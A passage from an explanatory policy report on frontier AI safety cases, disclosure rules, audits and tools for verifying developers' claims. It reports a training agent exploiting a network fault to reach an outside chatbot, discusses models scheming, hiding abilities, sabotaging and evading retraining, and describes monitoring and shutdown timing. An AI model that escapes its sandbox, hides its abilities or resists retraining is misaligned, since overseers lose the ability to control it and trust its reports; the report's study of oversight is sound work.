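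Even a complete set of published tests would cover only the models that companies handed over. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that testing through external interfaces before release provides little scrutiny of a developer's internal systems and practices. By the time OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, its agents had been reaching the internet from inside the company for weeks. A government tester with access only to that model could have asked every question it had prepared without learning that an OpenAI team had noticed something wrong.

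## What the evidence implies for safety cases

A safety case requires a company to set out in one argument why it thinks a model is safe and what could prove it wrong, which should make it harder for the company to overlook what one of its own teams has noticed. It is still a self-report, so although outsiders can often find a weak step in the argument just by reading it, they need access to check whether the evidence is true and whether the company left something out.

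### How a safety case is built

The writer of a safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "deploying this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. One example of a narrower claim, from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), is that a model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks.

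Each step from a safety case's main claim down to its evidence relies on an assumption. Breaking cyber risk down into a list of possible attacks assumes that the list is complete. Replacing "the model is bad at finding security flaws" with "the model failed this test" assumes that the test resembles real work. Goemans and colleagues write these assumptions out as "side-claims" so that readers can challenge each one separately. They also list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. For example, the people who chose the test tasks may have been under pressure to choose ones the model would fail.

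The top claim can rest on different kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. A control argument is that the model could do the harm, but the safeguards prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model behaves well even when it could do harm.

### Harder arguments for stronger models

The simplest safety case to argue is one based on inability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched an early example, in which the developer shows that its model stays below certain red lines for capability. OpenAI can no longer argue this way about hacking, because it announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. OpenAI now has to argue instead that its safeguards are good enough, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company.

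Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as "an aspirational north star". The company wanted structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* went further, introducing safety cases and a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

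According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage of development. During research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet rely on a model's good behavior alone. Once staff start using the model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code, so its good behavior matters much more. A convincing safety case for the research stage therefore proves little about the model's safety once staff are using it.

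*All the lab's AI safety plans: 2025 edition* quotes what appears to be an earlier commitment by Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic's risk reports make this kind of argument, mostly in prose. Because the reports separate the conclusion from the reasons, METR could accept the conclusion and still call some of the evidence inadequate.

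Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have not learned enough from older industries, and that safety cases for frontier AI depart from those industries' long-established practice.

### What a reader can check from the page

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, with very little help from the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes their review, which is a good test of how much outsiders can learn just by reading a safety case.

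The reviewers got quite far, but they had to supply their own definition of "severe harm" because the company had not given one. Their definition included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether "the model" included the memory, tools and other software around it.

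Google DeepMind argued that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops less skilled people from doing so. The reviewers also disputed this premise, which is central to the argument, and pointed to accidents that involved no stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If ordinary controls can miss honest mistakes that large, they might also miss sabotage by a model that is fairly bad at hiding it.

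These were careful objections to an unusually clear document, and the reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing it. But they could not check whether the reported test results were complete or whether the tested model matched the one in use. They could not even tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, in which case even an excellent argument would not have made the deployment safer.

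### One claim taken apart

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. The claim would be false for GPT-6 Astra, but a developer might make it about a weaker model. A simplified safety case for the claim could rest on seven sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Likely way it misleads | Least access that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has considered every kind of attack that matters | It omits one that its team did not think of | The written case, read by an outside security expert |
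| The test tasks resemble real attacks | They are harder than the attacks a novice needs help with | The tasks, and human results on them |
| The model scored below an apprentice | The company reported the best-looking of several runs | The full test logs |
| It would still do so with expert prompting or extra training | The company did not try hard enough, or the model hid its ability | A helpful-only version, with permission to retrain it |
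| The company removed hacking material from the training data | It filtered one dataset but not those it added later | Training records, and samples chosen by the examiner |
| Customers will get the model that was tested | The company changed the model or its tools afterwards | Version and release records |
| The company would spot a new kind of attack and withdraw the model within a week | The plan has never been tried | Incident records and an unannounced drill |

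Only the top row needs no access beyond the document, and even there the reader has to know a lot about hacking.

Only records can support the company's claim that it removed hacking material from the training data. If a tester finds that the model is bad at hacking, the company may have removed the material, or the model may have learned little from it. Testing could not confirm the claim, but it could disprove it, for example if the model recited a hacking manual that was supposed to be gone.

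Even with records, the examiner should choose which data to look at. Suppose one document in 1,000 still contains hacking material after filtering. A random sample of 1,000 documents would include at least one of them with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A sample of 5,000 would raise this to about 99%. If the company picked the sample, even 5,000 clean documents would show very little.

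By contrast, only testing can support the claim about expert prompting and extra training. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from a list of training documents, and a model that seems to have lost an ability may recover it after a little retraining. An examiner who could read every internal memo but not test the model would have to take this claim on trust.

The last row comes from the template by Goemans and colleagues, in which the developer addresses unforeseeable attacks by promising to watch for them. This approach can't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies. For other models, a real incident is a better test than a written plan. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents in training used a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected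 this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job.

OpenAI now has a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A safety case could cite this figure accurately and still mislead, because the figure excludes the time before the order, and in September the slow part was probably deciding to give it. OpenAI has partly addressed this by making a detected breach stop the job automatically. An examiner could stage a harmless breach to time the whole process.

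### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988, killing 167 people. A night crew had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the permit system meant to prevent this had broken down. He also found that government inspectors had visited the platform weeks earlier, but that their inspections were too superficial to be much use as a test of its safety.

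Cullen's inquiry is therefore evidence that direct access is not enough. Inspectors had visited the platform, but the company had not given them an account of what could destroy it and what was supposed to prevent that. Regulations introduced in 1992 required operators to submit a safety case, which the regulator had to accept before a platform could operate. Inspectors could then compare what they saw on board with what the company had promised. No American state requires a regulator to accept an AI developer's safety case before the developer releases a model.

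The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, shows how such a case can fail. Fourteen people died in September 2006 when one caught fire over Afghanistan, most likely because leaking fuel had reached a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, examined that case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the work as finished. It rated a fuel leak in the relevant area as improbable, although the fleet leaked fuel regularly. The ministry's own team failed to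 supervise the work properly.

The defense company QinetiQ, as independent adviser, was supposed to catch such errors. Haddon-Cave found that it supported the case without reading the reports properly. Nobody had given QinetiQ the job of proving the case wrong. Lack of independence or access was not the main problem, because QinetiQ was outside BAE Systems and presumably could have asked for more evidence.

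Haddon-Cave found the same weaknesses in other military safety cases. Many were far too long, came from outside consultants with little input from the people who operated the equipment, and went unused once finished. Audits often checked whether the company had followed the process instead of whether the aircraft was safe. He wanted safety cases renamed "risk cases" and kept short.

This advice conflicts a little with the requests of those who reviewed Google DeepMind's case. They asked for a description of the system and its surroundings, an analysis of hazards, and an estimate of how rigorous the case needed to be. Those requests are reasonable, but a developer could meet them with an 800-page document that nobody reads. A short argument, with references that an examiner can follow to the underlying records, is probably a better compromise.

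### Does arguing for safety make people blind to danger?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem with the Nimrod's safety case is built into the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that confirmation bias leads people who have to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers search for ways the system could cause an accident and then remove or control them.

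AI developers are at least as exposed to this as aircraft engineers. A team that expects its model to be harmless may choose test tasks that are too hard and feel reassured when the model fails them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) mostly concede Leveson's point and describe writing a safety case as "an example of motivated reasoning".

Defenders reply that every decision to approve a system rests on an argument, whether or not anyone writes it down. A company that releases a model because it passed ten tests is assuming that those tests cover what matters. Goemans and colleagues think that stating such assumptions helps people find exactly where they disagree. The Google DeepMind reviewers could challenge the premise about stealth only because the company had stated it.

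Barrett and colleagues would counter the bias itself with an opposing one. One team makes the strongest argument it can, then people from elsewhere in the company, and later outsiders, try to find flaws in it. They compare this to a trial, where nobody expects the defense lawyer to be impartial. Unlike a judge, however, the executives who decide between a safety team and its critics usually have a stake in the result, because they want to release the model.

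There is little evidence that safety cases or outside reviews reduce accidents. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defense system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, which is encouraging but only a single anecdote. Leveson complained that most of the literature explained how to write safety cases or gave opinions about them, with little data on whether they worked.

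Britain has had no offshore explosion on the scale of Piper Alpha since the safety case rules took full effect in the mid-1990s. However, such disasters are rare anyway. If they happen once every 20 years on average, the chance of getting through 30 years without one by luck is

$$e^{-30/20} \approx 0.22$$

Britain also changed its offshore regulator and required better emergency valves around the time it introduced safety cases, so even a real improvement would be hard to credit to safety cases. The best argument for them is probably that they give examiners something specific to challenge, which is a weaker claim than that they prevent accidents.

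### Why confidence figures are fragile

A decision-maker who reads a safety case may reasonably ask how confident the company is in it. Barrett and colleagues tried to answer this for a small part of the cyber template, the promise to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This part has seven components that all have to hold. For 95% confidence in the promise, each component needs about 99.3%:

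$$0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993$$

A complete safety case has many more components, and few people could honestly claim 99.3% confidence in any judgement about future attacks.

The result also depends on how one combines the doubts. With one set of illustrative inputs, Barrett and colleagues got a confidence of about 0.2 by multiplying the probabilities and zero by adding up the doubts, a more cautious method. The choice still matters with better inputs. If all seven components have 95% confidence, multiplying gives about 70% and adding up the doubts gives 65%. But if the same mistake would defeat all seven, for example because one team misunderstood the threat, the doubts overlap completely and overall confidence is 95%. A safety case rarely shows how much the doubts overlap.

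To supply the inputs, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, estimate the probability of each rebuttal to the template over several rounds. The copies estimated a 68% chance that overall test scores would miss a model's real abilities and a 19% chance that the model would scheme to get around retraining. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favor. This agreement shows that the method is repeatable, but the figures could still be wrong because copies of one model probably share its mistakes.

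Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical risk threshold because they thought it would suggest more rigor than the field has. Two of the Google DeepMind reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally and found the exercise useful but not the resulting numbers. A company can therefore use such estimates to decide which doubt to work on next, but a regulator would be mistaken to approve a model because its safety case scored 96%.

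### Giving the argument an opponent

QinetiQ's failure suggests that a safety case needs a named person whose job is to try to refute it. OpenAI's September guidelines come close to requiring this. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee has to write a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the training run.

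A dissenter on the company's payroll may still hold back, particularly after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety case program (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). A second dissenter from outside, whom the company neither chooses nor pays, would have less to lose. Publishing the dissent alongside the safety case would also make a weak dissent embarrassing.

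Whoever argues against a safety case needs enough access to test each of its claims. OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to check whether a safety case is valid. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), like Mowshowitz, describes their access as narrower than promised.

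General promises of access are hard to judge, so a safety case would do better to record next to each claim who checked it and what they were allowed to use. If an assessor read the training records but could not retrain the model, the case should mark the claim about training data as checked and the claim about hidden abilities as unchecked. The company would then find it harder to present a narrow review as approval of the whole argument.

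A safety case should also state when it stops being valid. Google DeepMind's did not, even though it relied on the models lacking certain abilities and the company was working to add some of them. The company assumed that if one model stayed below a warning threshold, models developed before the next regular test would too. Suppose the threshold is 40%, the current model scores 25%, and new models gain five points a month. New models would reach the threshold in three months, so a case that relies on tests every six months would be out of date half the time.

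The conditions should cover events as well as dates. New tools, wider use inside the company, a successful attack on a safeguard or a cut in monitoring could each invalidate an old case. OpenAI's guidelines provide for pausing affected training runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might undermine the case. An outside examiner should also be able to start that process, because the company may be slow to admit that its own argument has failed.

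Finally, the case should include the tests that went badly and any the company abandoned. A case that omits them can be selective even if every result in it is true. Failed tests matter even after the company has fixed the problems they revealed. Suppose testers try 100 ways around a safeguard and ten succeed. The company blocks those ten, repeats the same 100 and reports that none now works. Untried methods could still succeed close to 10% of the time, and a reader who sees only the second result would have no reason to suspect it.

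Companies have a good reason not to publish working attacks, but they can still tell the public how many attempts succeeded and when, and give the examiner the details. They can also have the next round of testing use methods that the engineers who made the fixes have not seen.

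## What the evidence implies for model reporting rules

Few developers have to write a safety case, but California requires a report on every new frontier model, and the EU expects a much longer one. Outsiders can confirm most of the items in California's report from public facts, but those items reveal little about how dangerous a model is. An examiner needs the company's records, the model or both to check the items that reveal more. The evidence favors rules that require companies to keep those records and let an examiner they did not choose check a random sample.

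### Which lines an outsider can check

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains the EU's rules for reports on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version. The main items in that report and in SB 53's transparency report are listed below, sorted by what it would take to check them.

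| What would check the item | EU Model Report | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | Versions on sale; the principles the model should follow; outside evaluators' published findings | Website; contact details; release date; languages; types of output; intended uses; restrictions |
| Records or staff | Training method and data; use inside the company; how it ran and scored tests; access it gave evaluators; how it decided to proceed; security; plans for the next six months | Steps taken under the company's framework; how far outside evaluators took part |
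| The model | Abilities and tendencies; test scores; how well safeguards work | Results of risk assessments, where they rest on tests |
| Nothing yet, because the item is a judgement | Size of each risk; why the risks are acceptable; what would undermine that conclusion | Conclusions about catastrophic risk |

Seven of California's eleven items are in the top row. Anyone can confirm them in a few minutes, and an error in one would rarely matter to safety. The other four apply only to large developers, who need only summarize them.

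Some reported items need two kinds of check. An examiner can repeat a test on the model to see whether the score is right, but needs the logs to see whether the company reported its first run or its best one.

A regulator can make some of a company's judgements checkable by asking for predictions. The Code already requires a general description of how a company's models may change over the next six months. If the company instead had to give a range for each important test score, and say it was 80% sure of each range, an examiner could later count how many scores fell within their ranges. About 16 of 20 predictions should come true. Assuming the predictions are independent, a company with good judgement would get 12 or fewer right only about 3% of the time. This would show whether the company tends to underestimate its own models, though not whether it is right about catastrophes.

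### Before and after the test

Polinsky and Shavell showed that a duty to disclose can discourage testing, so a reporting rule should also require tests. The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. This wording should stay current longer than a fixed list of tests, although the company initially decides what counts as state of the art. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the assessment methods in their own frameworks, so a company can limit its required testing by promising few tests.

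Neither text requires companies to register tests in advance. The FDA knows how many drug trials to expect because they are registered this way. An AI developer could file a short entry for each test, giving the model version, the tasks, the number of runs and the score that would change its decision. But AI testing is more improvised than drug trials, and engineers who had to file a form before trying a new prompt would probably try fewer prompts. So registration should cover only the tests a company will cite as evidence of safety, and the company can label all other tests as exploratory in its report.

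A company could cheat by running a test privately and registering it only after seeing the result. This is much easier with a test that takes an afternoon than with a trial that takes two years. An examiner would need the computing logs to detect this.

The Code comes close to requiring companies to report every run. It calls for "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", but the company decides which results are relevant. The company's report should also state how many times it ran each test, including runs it abandoned. This would take one line per test and would let readers account for cherry-picking.

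Companies must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples help a reader understand a test but are a weak check on its scoring. If the company mis-scored 5% of the answers, five samples would include a mis-scored one only about 23% of the time ($1 - 0.95^5$). The company draws the samples itself, so it could draw several sets and submit the most flattering. The AI Office could prevent this by choosing which transcripts to sample after the company had fixed its list of them.

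Finally, companies should have to keep the raw data. The Code requires them to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including results, for ten years, while SB 53 requires them to keep only the unredacted text of published documents, for five years. Descriptions are a poor substitute for transcripts, which in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment exposed two sabotaging models that the summaries did not. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since a million transcripts of 10,000 words each would take up roughly 60 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

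### How many claims to check

Examiners can't check everything, so they need to know how much a sample will tell them. Suppose that 5% of a company's claims are wrong. The chance that $n$ random checks find at least one wrong claim is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

If 5% of a developer's claims were wrong, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong claim. If each check took half a day, one person would need about six weeks. If only 1% of claims were wrong, the same chance would require 299 checks.

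The formula assumes a very large pool of claims. If a report contains 200 checkable claims and ten are wrong, 51 checks are enough. But examiners also miss errors, and if they recognize only half of the wrong claims they check, they need 119 checks from a large pool instead of 59.

An examiner who finds no errors in 59 random checks can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the claims are wrong. But if just one of the 200 claims is false, 59 random checks will miss it about 70% of the time, and that one error could be disastrous. The examiner should therefore always check the few claims on which the company's conclusion depends, and use random checks for the rest.

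Sampling from the report cannot reveal what the company left out. Financial auditors therefore also start from the underlying records and look for each one in the accounts. An AI examiner could pick 59 test runs at random from the computing logs and look for them in the report. If the company had omitted 5% of its runs, the examiner would have a 95% chance of picking at least one omitted run. This check is probably the most useful thing an examiner could do with access to records, and it requires no special knowledge of AI.

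### Who chooses and pays the examiner

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when somebody other than the factory chose them, paid them and re-checked their work. Few AI rules require that much independence. Under the Code, companies must give independent evaluators free access to a model on the market, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Companies normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These are good terms, but the company selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes.

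According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits only from 2030, to give the audit industry time to grow. California has since started to regulate the auditors instead. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire these organizations or auditors.

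In December 2026 a California legislator introduced the ASSURE Act, which would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

Payment is a harder problem because serious examinations are expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR spent them on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR could hardly have paid for the credits itself, but accepting them meant that the company under investigation supplied both the funding and the main tool.

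A levy on all developers would remove the first problem. If a thorough annual examination cost $10 million, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales. New York already makes large developers pay for its AI office. Examiners could avoid the second problem by running an open-weight model on their own machines, although that model would be somewhat less capable.

### Rewarding early confession

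Penalties should be lower for companies that promptly report their own mistakes, as Kaplow and Shavell's model implies. The discount should apply only if the company reports the mistake before anyone else raises it and has kept the relevant logs.

Regulators should also require a company to report the share of activity it monitors alongside its incident count, because a company that monitors very little will have few incidents to report.

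Companies also need to be able to report before they understand what happened. Under the Code, they report the basic facts first and an analysis of the causes later. The first report is due within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and did not meet SB 53's threshold, would probably fall under the Code's five-day deadline.

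### Models that never go on sale

Both kinds of report are tied to a model's release, so neither covers a model that only staff can use. This was the problem with Anthropic's research speed-up. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this gap to rules designed for products. The EU AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, but also counts a company's "own use" as putting a system into service, and the boundary between the two is unclear. SB 53 does cover internal use, but it requires companies to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company and does not define that term.

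An internal model may change every week, with no launch to trigger a new assessment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. A short version would be public, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. The proposal covers any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too.

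If companies will not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- What worrying behavior does the company watch for, and what will it do if it finds any?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to them?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially good because an examiner can count reviewed changes in the company's software records. Answers to the others could easily be vague. Charnock and colleagues chose the four partly because they would burden companies little, so they may not be the most revealing. Their longer list includes internal models' scores on public benchmarks, the kind of evidence METR relied on most at Anthropic.

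They gave lower priority to the number of internal deployments running at once, which seems a mistake. Without a list of the models in use, an examiner can't tell whether a report has left one out, and New York's registration rule identifies developers but not their internal systems. A confidential inventory, with the date each model became available to staff, would be short and give examiners a starting point.

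"Significant change" also needs a definition that the company can't stretch. For example, a rule could require a new report when a model becomes available to more than 100 employees or first gets permission to alter training code.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these reports would be hard to verify without access, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later count against them. Evidence from banks and factories suggests that written records do little to deter misleading reports when nobody checks them.

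### Proof without full access

Some technical tools let a company prove a specific fact without handing over its model. The simplest is a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters a single character of the file, the code changes. A company can send the regulator the hash of a test plan, log or set of weights on the day it creates the file, without revealing the contents. An examiner who sees the file later can confirm that it has not changed. Hashing costs almost nothing and programmers have relied on it for decades, but it does not prove that the file was accurate when the company created it.

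A secure computing environment can show which model answered an examiner's questions. It is a protected part of a computer that even the operator normally cannot read or alter. The chip signs a statement identifying the software and model it loaded. The examiner can question the model without seeing its weights, and the company never sees the questions. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips with these features. In one benchmark of Nvidia's H100, the features slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%.

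Secure environments are vulnerable because the developer usually owns the computers. In October 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret signing keys from Intel and AMD chips, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A dishonest owner could use such a key to forge the chip's signed statements. Secure environments are therefore more convincing when the machines are in a building the developer does not control.

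A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. It is a mathematical proof that a particular output came from a model with a particular hash, and anyone can verify it without seeing the weights. But producing one is slow. In 2024 a team at the University of Waterloo needed almost 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger and do thousands of such runs to write one long answer, so the method still looks like a research tool in 2026.

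Rerunning a sample is probably the best compromise for now. The company would register the hashes of its weights and outputs, and an examiner would rerun a random selection of requests on a trusted computer. If another model had produced 1% of the outputs, 299 reruns would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The examiner would have to allow for small differences between machines.

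None of these tools can prove that a company has no other model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. According to the paper, the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

### Who should run the checks

People who agree that someone should check these reports disagree about who should do it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing a broader bill, called for a "trust but verify" approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend it as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Under this approach, the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, because companies know the most about the technology,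 and government bodies verify their claims.

SB 53 relies far more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in it, and ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, warns that officials may be able to enforce it only in fairly egregious cases. Singer and colleagues think California will still have to build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

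Wills would give the job to public servants with powers like those of bank supervisors. They could start with informal advice and later delay a release or revoke a license if they found a serious danger. This approach is the best suited to internal models, because supervisors would not need to wait for a launch or know in advance what to request. It also gives a few officials a lot of power. In the abstract of his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, and argues that frontier AI is such a case.

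*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a system that relies mainly on private auditors. Its lowest level of assurance matches the best current practice and would apply to all frontier AI. The leading companies would soon move to the second level, at which auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organization. An audit finding would expire when the facts behind it changed. A new body would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the firms that audit public companies.

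Private auditors could probably start sooner than a new government agency, and they could work in several countries. But many of the paper's authors work for organizations that might carry out such audits, and the evidence from Gujarat gives reason for caution about relying on accreditation. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. If a regulator assigned the auditors and received their full reports, the paper's proposal would differ fairly little from Wills's.

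### The case for disclosure alone

Some people would require written reports from developers but not direct access. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the bill's reliance on transparency as a "very light-touch approach", and there are reasons to prefer such an approach.

Examiners may learn trade secrets that competitors would pay for, such as how a company speeds up its research. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. Examiners can read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, and rules can make them wait before joining a competitor. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but cannot remove it, because examiners will remember what they read.

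Access also creates security risks, and Wills concedes that hackers could target supervisors. The best answer is to leave the weights where they are and bring the examiners, or their tests, to the company's computers. Most of the checks described above need only logs and version records, which would do much less damage if stolen than the weights would.

Examiners may also become too friendly with the people they examine. The field is so small that one of the Carnegie report's writers now works at the California office that receives SB 53 reports, and another works at Anthropic. Using several examiners, rotating them and publishing their evidence would help. A regime without examiners avoids this problem but leaves the regulator with only the company's account.

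The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's audit laws because they would set up a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. Different audits in every state would be wasteful, but states could avoid this by accepting each other's audits. Auditors also don't need an agreed standard of AI safety to find out whether a company ran a test once or five times.

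Examinations cost little for companies this size. Lack of expertise is a bigger problem, since New York's office has only just started hiring and governments can't match AI companies' salaries. Wills suggests that governments attract people with the chance to serve the public and have real authority, which may work for a few dozen specialists. A new office could also begin with the work that needs the least expertise, such as comparing reports with logs, and assign outside specialists to test the models.
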